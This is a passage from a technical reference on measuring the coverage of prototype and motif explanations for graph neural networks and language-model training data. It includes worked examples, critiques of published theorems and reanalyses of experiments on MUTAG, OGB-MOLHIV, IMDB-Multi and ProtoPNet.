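The best set can change, though. In the six-input example, if similarity falls steadily from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1, A and B together score 3.7, while B and C score 3.4. A and B score higher because A is very close to the four middle inputs, even though neither A nor B is near the input at 2.2. Facility location can therefore leave an unusual input without an example if that improves the match for common ones.

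*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes MMD-critic, a method by Kim and colleagues that greedily selects prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset. It then adds a separate set of "criticisms", which are inputs that the prototypes represent poorly. In the six-input example, A and B would be prototypes and the input at 2.2 would probably be a criticism.

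### Coverage and redundancy in explanations of language models

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, apply facility location to a different kind of explanation, one that explains a single output of a language model by showing a few of the model's training documents. Other methods estimate how much each document influenced the output, and existing systems often show the documents with the highest estimates. These documents can be near-copies of one another, or outliers that rank highly for almost any output.

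Their selection method combines influence with coverage. At each step it considers the 100 top-ranked documents and adds the one with the highest value of:

(gain in F + 1)ʷ / cost¹⁻ʷ

More influential documents get a lower penalty. With w = 0 the method follows the influence ranking, and with w = 1 it considers only coverage.

In a case study of one output, the five top-ranked documents included several with very similar prompts. The selection kept two of these at w = 0.25 and one at both 0.5 and 0.75. The selected documents also covered more of the space that the 100 candidates occupied.

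To test this on 1,000 outputs, Schoenegger and Roth used gradients, which record how training on a text would change the model's parameters. Their score measures how well a weighted average of the selected documents' gradients reproduces the gradient for the output. It is in decibels, where every 10 decibels means a tenfold change in the squared error. A score of 0 is what an all-zero gradient would get. The table gives scores for ten documents, using two influence estimates based on gradients and a simpler ranking, BM25, based on shared words:

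| Selection | Gradient-based estimates | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Facility location, w = 0.5 | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Facility location, w = 1 | −19.5 and −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random documents | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Bottom of the ranking | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Coverage helped most when combined with a good ranking. With BM25, weighting both ranking and coverage raised the score by about 8 decibels, but selecting for coverage alone lowered it by about 7. With the gradient-based estimates, selecting for coverage alone roughly halved the error, but the result was still far worse than picking documents at random, evidently because the 100 candidates it selected from were poorly chosen.

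The least influential documents score higher than random ones, but this doesn't make them good explanations. Their score is almost exactly what an all-zero gradient would get, so they may just have very small gradients. Schoenegger and Roth instead suggest that these documents score higher because removing them is least likely to change the output, and they agree that the scores are not high in absolute terms.

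As a check, they trained the models for one step on the selected documents and measured whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random documents did. The correlation with their score was negligible across all selections (0.09) but was 0.58 among selections above 0 decibels. They used models with at most about a billion parameters and did not test whether people find the less redundant selections more helpful.

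### Greedy gain area and overlap

Two explanation sets can have the same coverage even if every motif contributes in one of them and a single motif does all the work in the other. Saha and Bandyopadhyay therefore add two measures. The first is the greedy gain area. To calculate it, put the motifs in greedy order, record the coverage αⱼ after each motif j, and average over all K motifs:

greedy gain area = (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K) / K

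The second is overlap. It counts how often motifs cover inputs that another motif already covers, relative to the number of inputs covered at least once:

overlap = (sum of the motifs' separate counts − inputs covered at least once) / (inputs covered at least once)

Overlap ranges from 0, when no input has more than one motif within the radius, to K − 1, when all the motifs cover the same inputs. Overlap plus 1 is the average number of motifs per covered input.

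Suppose a class has ten inputs and three motifs. The first motif covers inputs 1 to 5, the second covers 4 to 7, and the third covers 1, 2 and 8. Greedy order starts with the first motif, which covers 50% of the inputs. The second adds inputs 6 and 7, which raises coverage to 70%, and the third adds input 8, which raises it to 80%. The greedy gain area is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.67. The motifs' separate counts add up to 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, but together they cover eight different inputs, so overlap is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5.

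Other sets of three motifs can reach the same coverage in different ways:

| Set | Inputs covered by each motif | Coverage | Greedy gain area | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping | 5, 4, 3 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Separate | 3, 3, 2 | 80% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Identical | 8, 8, 8 | 80% | 0.80 | 2 |
| One useful motif | 8, 0, 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |

A larger greedy gain area isn't necessarily better. The area equals coverage when the first motif covers everything the full set covers, as in the last two rows. Saha and Bandyopadhyay interpret this as a sign of a concise explanation when coverage is high, and of an explainer that keeps producing the same motif when coverage is low.

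They also sampled 1,000 sets of ten random points in a classifier's embedding space, and found that sets with equal coverage often differed in greedy gain area. They conclude that a set can combine high coverage, a high greedy gain area and low overlap. But the set in the last row of the table has this combination, and two of its three motifs cover nothing. Listing how many new inputs each motif covers would reveal this. Bien and Tibshirani print that number above each prototype, followed by the number of inputs it wrongly covers.

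Overlap is still useful for comparing explainers with similar coverage. On the mutagenic class of MUTAG, XGNN and PAGE have almost the same coverage, but XGNN's overlap is 7.3 and PAGE's is 5.6. An average covered compound therefore has about eight of XGNN's ten motifs within the radius, and between six and seven of PAGE's. Since a larger radius tends to increase overlap, this comparison only holds at the radius used.

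Saha and Bandyopadhyay's Theorem 6 uses the greedy gain area to guarantee how much coverage the first t motifs keep:

αₜ ≥ K · (greedy gain area) − (K − t) · coverage

This reference's calculation shows that the limit is wrong as stated. For the partly overlapping set and t = 2, the right-hand side is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the first two motifs would have to cover at least 120% of the inputs, but they cover 70%. The proof reverses an inequality when it replaces the larger weights on the early motifs with smaller ones. Dividing the right-hand side by t corrects this and gives a lower limit of 60% here. The limit isn't needed in practice, because anyone who has calculated the greedy gain area already knows every αₜ.

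### Similar class scores, different coverage

In the MixedShapes experiment, each graph contains one of its class's two shapes, and the classifier labelled about 96% of the graphs correctly. Explanation sets with only one shape per class (stars for one class and grids for the other) had much lower coverage than sets with both shapes, although their mean class scores were similar.

In the one-shape sets, the motifs covered largely the same graphs, so coverage stopped rising after the first few. In the two-shape sets, coverage kept rising as more motifs were added. The graphs also tended to be closer to their nearest motif in the two-shape sets, which suggests that the difference in coverage wasn't just due to the choice of radius.

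In this experiment, Saha and Bandyopadhyay left a shape out on purpose. With real data, a flat coverage curve doesn't show whether the explainer has missed a pattern or whether the remaining inputs share no pattern.

### Do motifs that add no coverage add anything?

Saha and Bandyopadhyay propose using the coverage curve to decide when to stop generating motifs. Their Theorem 4 concerns sufficiency risk, the error left when class scores are predicted from motif membership alone. It states that if each motif after the first t adds at most ε to coverage, then:

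(risk with the first t motifs) − (risk with all K) ≤ ¼ · (coverage − αₜ) ≤ ¼ · (K − t) · ε

For example, if the last six of ten motifs each add at most 1% to coverage, leaving them out would raise the risk by at most 0.015. If they add none, leaving them out would not change the risk.

The following counterexample is this reference's own, not a published result. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, z, and the head gives the class score 0.75 + 0.5z. The score changes by 0.5 per unit of distance, so L is 0.5 and the recommended radius, 1/(2L), is 1. Two equally common inputs lie at z = 0.4 and z = −0.4, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The two motifs lie at z = 0 and z = 0.4.

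| Motifs | Coverage | Groups of scores | Sufficiency risk | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 only | 100% | {0.95, 0.55} | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| At 0.4 only | 100% | {0.95, 0.55} | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Both | 100% | {0.95} and {0.55} | 0 | 0.02 |

Either motif alone covers both inputs, so adding the second doesn't increase coverage. It still lowers the risk from 0.04 to 0, although Theorem 4 implies that it can't. With both motifs, the input at 0.4 belongs to the motif at 0.4 and the other input belongs to the motif at 0, so membership separates the two scores perfectly.

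The proof wrongly subtracts one upper limit from another. Two risks that are below 0.04 and 0.02 can differ by more than 0.02. The proof also drops the part of the certificate that depends on distances inside the radius, although extra motifs can reduce those distances. The certificate itself falls by at least half in this example, so the theorem fails even as a claim about certified improvement.

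A flat coverage curve is also a poor reason to stop generating new motifs. Saha and Bandyopadhyay write that once the curve has flattened, further motifs can't meaningfully reduce the risk. But in MixedShapes, their own sets with motifs of only one shape had flat curves, even though motifs of the other shape would have covered many more graphs. Theorem 4 compares only existing motifs, so even a correct version couldn't rule out a better motif that the explainer hasn't found.

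A better stopping rule would track the average of min(L²D², ¼), the certificate at the recommended radius, after each new motif. This average falls when the new motif covers new inputs or is closer to already covered inputs than earlier motifs were. With enough data, one can instead measure the stand-in's risk directly on held-out inputs after each addition. Either method would have detected the second motif's contribution in the example. Neither can show that the explainer has no more patterns to find, so the inputs that remain uncovered are also worth examining.

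## What does low coverage reveal?

Low coverage may mean that the examples are poor, but good examples can also have low coverage if the class varies widely or the radius is too small. Comparing the explanation set with real inputs from the same class helps tell these cases apart.

### The real-input baseline

To calculate this baseline, draw as many real inputs from the class as the explanation set has examples, treat them as prototypes, and measure their coverage at the same radius. Average the result over a few hundred random draws. Then let greedy selection choose the same number of real inputs, which shows roughly how much a well-chosen set could cover. (The real graphs that Huang and colleagues compared with GCFExplainer came from the opposite class, so they don't serve this purpose.)

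The baseline inputs should come from one half of the data, and coverage should be measured on the other half, because each input covers itself. If the same data were used for both, ten prototypes in a class of 60 inputs would reach 17% coverage even if they resembled no other input.

Suppose ten motifs cover 40% of a class. If ten random real inputs cover 80%, then the class is compact enough and the radius wide enough, so the problem lies in the motifs or in how the classifier embeds them. If even the greedy selection covers only 45%, the motifs do almost as well as any ten real inputs could, and the cause is more likely to be the class, the number of examples or the radius. More specific checks can then narrow it down:

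| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The motifs resemble no real input | Compare their structure with that of real inputs |
| The set lacks a common pattern | See whether one uncovered input lies within the radius of many others |
| The class has no compact pattern | See whether each extra real input, chosen greedily, covers little besides itself |
| The set has too few examples | Add examples and see whether coverage keeps rising |
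| The radius is too small | Count the inputs that have no other real input within the radius |
| The classifier embeds a small motif far from the larger graphs that contain it | Embed the motif as part of a larger graph |

### Generated motifs that resemble no molecule

Saha and Bandyopadhyay had three explainers produce ten motifs for each class of several real datasets. XGNN and GNNInterpreter generate their motifs, while PAGE extracts them from the data. Besides MUTAG, the datasets included REDDIT-Binary, whose graphs are online threads with users as nodes and replies as edges, and OGB-MOLHIV, which contains 41,127 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. Each cell gives the coverage, with the mean class score in brackets:

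| Dataset and class | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.773 (0.966) | 0.411 (0.987) | 0.778 (0.992) |
| MUTAG, non-mutagenic | 0.885 (1.000) | 0.599 (1.000) | 0.823 (0.926) |
| REDDIT-Binary, class 0 | 0 (0.003) | 0.864 (0.844) | 0.799 (0.776) |
| REDDIT-Binary, class 1 | 0 (0.357) | 0.772 (0.975) | 0.575 (0.745) |
| OGB-MOLHIV, non-HIV | not run | 0.431 (0.929) | 0.311 (0.937) |

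On the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter's motifs had a higher class score than XGNN's but covered only about half as many compounds. The published margins of error are too small to explain this gap. On the non-mutagenic class, the margins overlap, so the difference is less certain.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute the gap to chemical constraints. XGNN penalises impossible bonds, and PAGE's motifs are connected pieces of real molecules. GNNInterpreter has no such constraints, and it produced disconnected, chemically invalid graphs. The two didn't test this explanation by adding or removing constraints, but the REDDIT-Binary results are consistent with it, since threads have no valency rules and GNNInterpreter had the highest coverage on both classes.

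*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) includes a safeguard against unrealistic motifs, since the graph with the highest class score may lie far from the data. It maximises the class score (before softmax) plus a bonus for cosine similarity between the motif's embedding and the average embedding of the class. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

This safeguard is weak because the average may not be close to any input. Suppose half of a class's embeddings point in one direction and the other half point at 90° to it. If all have the same length, their average lies at 45° to both groups. A motif that matches the average perfectly would cover none of them at a radius of 29°. In *MAGE*, Yu and Gao (2025) also blame average embeddings for GNNInterpreter's frequent failure to find valid parts of molecules, such as rings.

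Even a motif close to the average can be meaningless. In *GIN-Graph*, Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) show two invalid graphs for MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, both with class scores of nearly 100% and cosine similarities above 0.9. One has almost every possible edge, and the other is a chain of atoms. They therefore reject any graph whose number of edges per node is more than three standard deviations from the class mean. For this class, the accepted range is about 0.99 to 1.25. A complete graph of ten nodes has 4.5 edges per node and a chain of ten has 0.9, so both are rejected.

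But an NO2 group, which Yue and colleagues themselves give as an example of a good small-scale explanation, would fail too, because it has two bonds and three atoms, or 0.67 edges per node. Their test is therefore better suited to prototypes, which should look like whole inputs. For a small motif, it makes more sense to check whether the motif, or something very close to it, occurs inside real inputs.

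XGNN's coverage was zero for every class in the social-network data. The average REDDIT-Binary graph has about 430 users, but XGNN produced only single nodes and simple lines. The class scores of 0.003 and 0.357 were enough to show this failure, because the classifier would assign a graph with either score to the other class. Coverage was more informative on IMDB-Multi, a dataset of actors' networks in three classes. XGNN's class scores there were between 0.499 and 0.544, above the 0.333 of an even split, so the motifs would seem at least partly right from the scores alone.

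### Coverage and Wasserstein distance

Saha and Bandyopadhyay also tested whether explanation sets with low coverage differ from the class as a whole. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, W1. If the class and the explanation set were two piles of sand of equal weight, each spread evenly over its members, W1 would be the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other.

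Suppose a class has three inputs at 0 and one at 1, and the explanation set has one example at 0 and one at 1. Three quarters of the class's inputs are at 0, but only half of the explanation set's examples are. Matching the two distributions requires moving a quarter of the probability mass a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.25.

One study generated 1,000 explanation sets for each class of the 4Shapes dataset and grouped them by coverage. In the groups with higher coverage, the Wasserstein distances were smaller and varied less. The study takes this as confirmation that coverage reflects how well a set matches the class.

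Part of this link has to hold mathematically. The sand that ends up at an input must come from some example, so it travels at least that input's nearest distance. W1 is therefore at least as large as the average nearest distance. The share of inputs with a nearest distance above r can't exceed the average nearest distance divided by r, so if both measures use the same distance:

coverage(r) ≥ 1 − W1/r

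At radius 0.5, a set with a W1 of 0.1 must cover at least 80% of the class, and a set that covers only 41% must have a W1 of at least 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.3. Low coverage therefore sets a minimum on how much the set differs from the class. A set with high coverage can still differ from the class. In the four-input example, every input coincides with an example, so coverage is 100% at any radius, but W1 is 0.25.

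### Missing patterns and partly learned inputs

An explanation set can also have low coverage because it represents one part of a class well and omits another, as the one-shape sets in MixedShapes did. In that case the uncovered inputs tend to lie close together. If one of them has most of the others within its radius, adding it to the set would cover those inputs too.

GNNInterpreter's ten motifs for mutagenic compounds together cover 41% of the class, at most 10 percentage points more than the best motif covers alone. Their overlap is 6.6, so an average covered compound has 7.6 of the ten motifs within the radius. An average motif therefore covers 0.76 × 41%, or about 31%, of the class, and the best motif covers at least that much. More motifs of the same kind would probably add little.

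Lu and colleagues describe a preference for fully learned graphs, which might cause a search to keep returning to the same part of a class. Comparing the class scores of covered and uncovered inputs can test for this. If the covered inputs average 0.98 and the uncovered ones 0.7, the preference for high scores is a likely cause. Adding real inputs from the uncovered group would then be more useful than adding more high-scoring motifs.

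Lu and colleagues also found two distinct structures within one class of REDDIT-Binary. One group of threads labelled "discussion" has many branching replies, while in another most replies go to a few central users. The fragment that best separated discussions from question-and-answer threads was a star with an extra branch for the first group and a fragment typical of question-and-answer threads for the second. An explanation that showed only branching would miss the second group, even though the classifier gives both groups the same label.

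### When ten examples are too few

On the non-HIV class of OGB-MOLHIV, neither of the two explainers tested reached coverage of 0.5, although both had class scores above 0.9. XGNN wasn't tested because it can't process the dataset's node features. About 96% of the molecules belong to this class, so ten motifs had to represent nearly 40,000 molecules. Molecules are in this class because they don't inhibit HIV, so they needn't share any structure.

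However, a class without a shared structure can still be compact in embedding space. Lu and colleagues report that no consistent structural traits define the non-mutagenic compounds in MUTAG, yet XGNN and PAGE covered more than 80% of that class. The classifier may place compounds without a mutagenic pattern close together, whatever else they contain. Coverage therefore depends on how varied the embeddings are, which can't be judged from the molecules' appearance.

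Saha and Bandyopadhyay conclude that more motifs would not have helped on the non-HIV class, because the greedy gain areas are close to the coverage. That conclusion is doubtful for PAGE, which has an area of 0.215 and a coverage of 0.311. PAGE would have about the same area if its coverage had risen in equal steps over the first seven motifs and then stopped. An eleventh motif might add little, but the figures don't rule out a slow further rise.

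GNNInterpreter's figures for this class are inconsistent. Coverage of 0.431 and overlap of 7.944 imply that the average motif covers 39% of the class. The first motif in greedy order covers at least as much as the average one, so the greedy gain area should be at least 0.39, but the published value is 0.362. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, unless they come from different sets of motifs or are averages over several runs.

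The real-input baseline would be more informative than the greedy gain area, but the published results don't include it. If ten well-chosen real molecules covered 80% of the class, both explainers would have done badly. If they covered 45%, GNNInterpreter's 43% would be close to the best possible with ten examples. In that case, if coverage kept rising steadily with 50 or 100 real molecules, that would suggest the class contains many separate groups, each needing its own example.

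If most molecules have no other molecule within the radius, no short list of real molecules can cover them, and the radius is the first thing to question. It may be too small here, because the method for calculating L from the final layer makes it stricter than the proof requires.

### Small motifs and the graphs that contain them

A motif can have low coverage even when it is exactly the pattern that the classifier relies on, because the explainer presents the motif alone, while the inputs in the class contain it as part of a larger graph. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a related problem with fidelity measures. These measures feed the model an explanatory subgraph on its own, which is unlike the graphs the model was trained on.

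The effect on distance is easy to calculate for a network that averages its node vectors. Suppose a motif makes up a share p of a graph's nodes. Let m be the average vector of the motif's nodes and b the average vector of the rest. If joining the two parts doesn't change the node vectors, then:

embedding of the whole graph = p·m + (1 − p)·b

distance from the motif to the whole graph = (1 − p)·‖m − b‖

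For a motif of five nodes in a graph of 25, p is 0.2, so the whole graph lies 80% of the way from the motif to the rest of the graph. Angular distance doesn't remove this effect. If m and b have the same length and are at 90° to each other, the angle between the motif and the whole graph is about 76°, far outside a radius of 29°. (In a real network, nodes near the join also take in information from the other part, so these figures are only approximate.)

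Lu and colleagues found such a gap in BA-2Motifs, where every graph is a random network with either a house or a five-node cycle attached. They embedded the explanatory fragments alone and compared these embeddings with those of the full graphs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when two groups of points have the same distribution. For reference, they shuffled the two groups together ten times and measured the discrepancy between random halves. The discrepancy for the house fragments was within the range of the shuffled groups, but the discrepancy for the cycle fragments was above it.

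One way to check whether isolation explains low coverage is to attach the motif to several networks like those in the real inputs and measure coverage again. The same networks without the motif should serve as a control, since they might raise coverage on their own. Isolation doesn't always matter, though. In 4Shapes, the correct shapes had higher coverage than random networks even though Saha and Bandyopadhyay embedded the shapes without attaching them to anything.

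### Random graphs that trigger a class

The random networks in that comparison were the same kind as the backbones of the 4Shapes graphs. Each graph in the dataset is a random backbone with one or more copies of its class's shape attached. The classifier labelled 93% of the test graphs correctly.

In three of the four classes, the shapes had both the higher class scores and the higher coverage. In class 2, the backbones had higher class scores than the correct shapes but much lower coverage. (Class 2 contains either grids or lollipops, because the paper lists the shapes in two different orders.)

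To find out why, Saha and Bandyopadhyay gave the classifier random graphs of a different kind, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected. The classifier assigned these to class 2 as well, with high confidence. They conclude that it predicts class 2 whenever there is no convincing evidence of the other three shapes.

Other researchers have found the same kind of rule. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a graph network made of decision trees, whose rules a person can read directly. Trained to tell graphs with houses from graphs with cycles, the network learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Lu and colleagues' own classifier seemed to detect the triangle in the house and label any graph without one as a cycle. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that an explainer can't find the motif of a default class, because the model doesn't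 use it.

The test with random graphs shows which class the classifier assigns by default, since it must assign a class even to a graph with none of the four shapes. The test doesn't prove that the shape in class 2 has no effect on its predictions. To test the shape itself, one could remove it from real class 2 graphs, or attach it to graphs that contain another class's shape, and see whether the prediction changes. Saha and Bandyopadhyay report neither experiment.

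Whether low coverage refutes an explanation depends on which claim it is used to support. Few graphs in class 2 lie near a bare backbone, which refutes the claim that bare backbones are typical of the class. The claim that they trigger class 2 still holds, because they get high class scores. Wang and Shen call high-scoring graphs outside the data "mathematically legitimate", but warn that such graphs may reveal nothing about how the model reasons on real data.

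A high class score with low coverage is therefore a reason to investigate further. It could come from a default class or from an unusual graph that happens to score high. Testing other graphs that share the suspected trigger but differ in every other way helps distinguish the two. The second kind of random graph provided this test for class 2. If the classifier had rejected those graphs, the backbones' high scores would have needed another explanation.

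Such motifs are most useful for predicting what a classifier will do with inputs unlike its training data. Lu and colleagues warn that their classifier could label any new graph containing a triangle as a house. The 4Shapes classifier can assign a graph to class 2 with high confidence even when the graph contains none of the four shapes. The correct shapes have higher coverage but do not reveal this behavior.

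## What does high coverage leave unknown?

High coverage means that most of a class lies near the examples. It does not show whether the examples are just as near to other classes, or whether the classifier relies on something that the examples don't reveal and a human reader wouldn't notice.

### Coverage near 100%

IMDB-Multi contains 1,500 networks of actors, with links between those who appeared in the same film. The three classes are action, comedy and drama. Saha and Bandyopadhyay found that GNNInterpreter and PAGE both covered more than 90% of every class:

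| Class | Explainer | Coverage | Overlap | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | GNNInterpreter | 0.911 | 8.6 | 0.650 |
| 0 | PAGE | 0.947 | 9.0 | 0.955 |
| 1 | GNNInterpreter | 0.956 | 9.0 | 0.754 |
| 1 | PAGE | 0.996 | 9.0 | 0.856 |
| 2 | GNNInterpreter | 0.976 | 9.0 | 0.711 |
| 2 | PAGE | 0.966 | 9.0 | 0.855 |

With ten motifs, overlap reaches its maximum of 9 only if every covered graph has all ten motifs within the radius. Any one of PAGE's motifs for class 1 would therefore have covered 99.6% of the class alone.

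Saha and Bandyopadhyay conclude that a few motifs are enough to explain these classes. They would be right if the classifier placed each class in its own small region of embedding space. But a radius wide enough to include almost any realistic network would produce the same figures. The radius excludes XGNN's single nodes and simple lines, but this is a weak test because the average graph in the dataset has about 20 actors and 97 links.

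The classes may also lack distinctive patterns. In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, five graph networks labelled only 43.7% to 45.2% of IMDB-Multi graphs correctly, when random guessing among three classes would get about a third right. Saha and Bandyopadhyay report 83.5% for their classifier, a graph isomorphism network (GIN). The GIN among the other five reached 45.0%, so the type of network doesn't explain the gap. If the genres are as hard to tell apart as the lower scores suggest, a motif near most graphs in one class will probably be near most graphs in the others too.

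Coverage does not measure distances inside the radius, so explanation sets with coverage this high can also differ in ways the figure does not show. On class 0, the two explainers differ by less than four percentage points in coverage but by 0.3 in mean class score.

Two further calculations would help determine whether the high coverage comes from a simple class or a wide radius. The first is the real-input baseline, which is the coverage of a single graph drawn at random from class 1. If that graph also covers 99% of the class, PAGE's 99.6% is unremarkable. The second is the share of classes 0 and 2 that the class 1 motifs cover.

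### Coverage of other classes

Inputs of other classes don't enter the calculation of coverage, however close to the examples they are.

Suppose that each of three classes contains 500 graphs, and that a set of motifs for class 1 covers 495 graphs of its own class. The table shows two possibilities for the other classes:

| | Class 0 graphs covered | Class 1 graphs covered | Class 2 graphs covered | Coverage | Purity |
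|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact class | 25 | 495 | 40 | 99% | 88% |
| Radius too wide | 485 | 495 | 490 | 99% | 34% |

Purity here is the share of all covered graphs that belong to class 1. (ProbCover's purity rule is stricter, because a single input from another class makes a whole ball impure.) In the bottom row, purity is 34% and class 1 makes up 33% of the dataset, so a reader who knows that a graph lies near one of these motifs learns almost nothing about its class. Coverage is 99% in both rows, so only purity distinguishes them.

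For if-then rules, the measure that corresponds to purity is precision: of the inputs that meet the rule's condition, the share that the classifier assigns to the class the rule predicts. Suppose a classifier labels 120 of 200 compounds mutagenic. An NO2 group occurs in 90 of these 120 compounds and in 10 of the other 80. All 200 contain carbon. Two possible rules then compare as follows:

| Condition for "mutagenic" | Coverage of the mutagenic class | Precision |
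|---|---|---|
| Contains an NO2 group | 90/120 = 75% | 90/100 = 90% |
| Contains carbon | 120/120 = 100% | 120/200 = 60% |

The carbon rule has the higher coverage, but its precision is no better than that of labelling every compound mutagenic. Widening a radius has the same effect as loosening a condition, but a chemist can see that "contains carbon" is too broad and can't tell that from a radius of 0.5. Purity is therefore even more important for prototypes and motifs than precision is for rules.

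Unlike Bien and Tibshirani's penalty, Saha and Bandyopadhyay's measures don't count the inputs of other classes that the motifs cover. Counting them would require only the distances from the same motifs to those inputs.

Monke and colleagues provide evidence that how well prototypes represent the data and how well they agree with the model are separate properties. They tested ten prototype models, with four prototypes each, on ECG200, a dataset of normal and abnormal heartbeats. Their "input completeness" measure resembles coverage but counts clusters of inputs. A cluster counts if a prototype is closer to its centre than its members are on average. Their "correctness" measure is the share of inputs that get the same predicted class as their prototype.

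Three of the models had a correctness of 1.00 and an input completeness of 0, so their prototypes matched every prediction without representing any cluster. The model with the highest input completeness, 0.80, had a correctness of 0.78, so it classified about a fifth of its heartbeats differently from the prototypes meant to represent them. Some of these mismatches may come from the decoder, which must turn each prototype back into a heartbeat before the model can classify it.

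### A class without a general pattern

A similar mismatch appears in OGB-MOLHIV, where about 4% of the molecules inhibit HIV. GNNInterpreter covered 81.2% of the molecules that the classifier labels as inhibitors, and PAGE covered 73.7%. Both methods covered far less of the non-HIV class. But the mean class scores were only 0.449 for GNNInterpreter and 0.578 for PAGE.

The mean score of GNNInterpreter's motifs for "inhibitor" is below 0.5, so at least one of them must get the label "non-HIV". Probably most of them do, because the published spread is only 0.004. Motifs with the wrong label can still cover inhibitors, because at the recommended radius a motif with a score of 0.45 can cover a molecule with a score of 0.9.

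Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute the low scores to memorisation. With so few inhibitors to learn from, they argue, the classifier memorised particular molecules and never learned a general pattern, so the explainers had no convincing motif to find. To test this, they took 50 molecules that the classifier had labelled as inhibitors and deleted up to three random atoms from each. Deleting one atom changed the label of 67% of the molecules, and deleting three changed the label of 94%. (Since 67% of 50 isn't a whole number, the first figure may be an average over repeated deletions.)

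The experiment shows that these predictions are fragile, which memorisation would explain. But the molecules' scores may also have been only just above 0.5, so that any small change pushed them below it, or the classifier may label any damaged molecule "non-HIV" by default. Deleting atoms from non-HIV molecules, which the published experiment didn't do, would show how often labels change in the other direction. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on training molecules and new ones would test memorisation more directly. Its overall accuracy of 97% is little help, since always answering "non-HIV" would be about 96% accurate.

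Whatever the cause, the coverage figures don't reveal the problem, because molecules can lie near a motif in embedding space without sharing a structure.

Purity is especially important when a class is rare. Suppose a classifier labels 400 of 10,000 molecules as inhibitors, and a set of motifs covers 80% of these but only 5% of the rest. The motifs then cover 320 molecules labelled as inhibitors and 480 others, so purity is only 40%. They still separate the classes to some extent, because they cover inhibitors at 16 times the rate of other molecules. Reporting the coverage of each class along with purity would show both the separation and the low purity.

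### Coverage guaranteed by the method

Some methods reach full coverage by construction. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) presents a local explainer for molecules that looks for three kinds of explanation. A factual explanation is a small set of edges, usually chemical bonds, sufficient to preserve the prediction. A counterfactual is a small set of deletions that changes the prediction. An "exemplar" is an altered version of the molecule that keeps the same prediction, so it is not a typical example of a class. Coverage is the share of molecules for which the search finds a valid explanation, which matches the DFKI catalogue's general definition.

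The factual explanations had 100% coverage on all five datasets. Sarvmaili calls this "expected" and does not treat it as evidence that the method ranks edges well. The search starts with the highest-ranked edge and adds more until the classifier gives the original label with at least 80% of its original confidence. If nothing smaller works, the search ends with the whole molecule, which always passes. The size of the explanations is more informative. On average, they kept 8.6% to 15.5% of the edges, depending on the dataset.

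Even these small explanations may contain edges that the prediction didn't need. As a control, Sarvmaili removed every edge but kept the atoms. This input passed the same test in 48.6% to 91.7% of the selected cases, depending on the dataset, because the network still received the atoms' features. In those cases, the classifier didn't need the explanation's edges to make its prediction.

The explanations also changed when the search started from different random values. Factual explanations for the same molecule from two runs shared on average only 6% to 42% of the edges that appeared in either one. Coverage was 100% each time because it requires only that some valid explanation exists.

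Exemplars had coverage of 98.9% to 100%, but a simple method that deletes one edge at a time did at least as well. Coverage for counterfactuals ranged from 4.8% to 67.6%. This coverage is more informative because the search for counterfactuals can fail, but it depends heavily on the last step of the search. Another explainer, CF², covered 2.8% of a sample from the BBBP dataset when it chose its deletions by a fixed threshold. When Sarvmaili kept CF²'s ranking of the edges but tried deletions in that order until the prediction changed, coverage rose to 63.9%, almost the same as MPGE's 65.3%.

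Explanation sets can also have guaranteed coverage, as when Bien and Tibshirani's method made every spoken vowel its own prototype. A control like the molecule without edges would help here too, such as measuring how much of a class another class's prototypes cover. If they cover nearly as much as the correct prototypes do, the coverage of the correct prototypes means little.

### Similar embeddings, different evidence

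Even when coverage and purity are both high, an input and its nearest example may have similar embeddings for reasons that the example doesn't show. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of this using ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. ProtoPNet might identify a bird's species because the bird's head resembles the head of a known bird of that species, and it shows the user both patches as its explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that for this explanation to work, the network should give two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person.

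They tested this in both directions with photographs of 200 bird species. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for a person to see, tuned to shift the network's attention. The network then matched the head in its prototype to the bird's stomach, sometimes with a higher similarity score than the real head had received. The network still named the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

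In the other experiment, they trained networks on photographs of birds, with the photographs of half the species heavily JPEG-compressed, which leaves traces that people barely notice. On uncompressed photographs of those species, similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces, but the explanation showed only two matching parts of birds.

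The JPEG experiment raises the possibility that coverage is high partly because of compression when a class and its prototypes both include compressed photographs. A reader would attribute the match to beaks and feathers. Uncompressed copies of the same photographs could then fall outside the radius even though they look identical.

The noise experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because someone has to design such noise. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate both effects with selected examples, and they don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but lowers accuracy somewhat.

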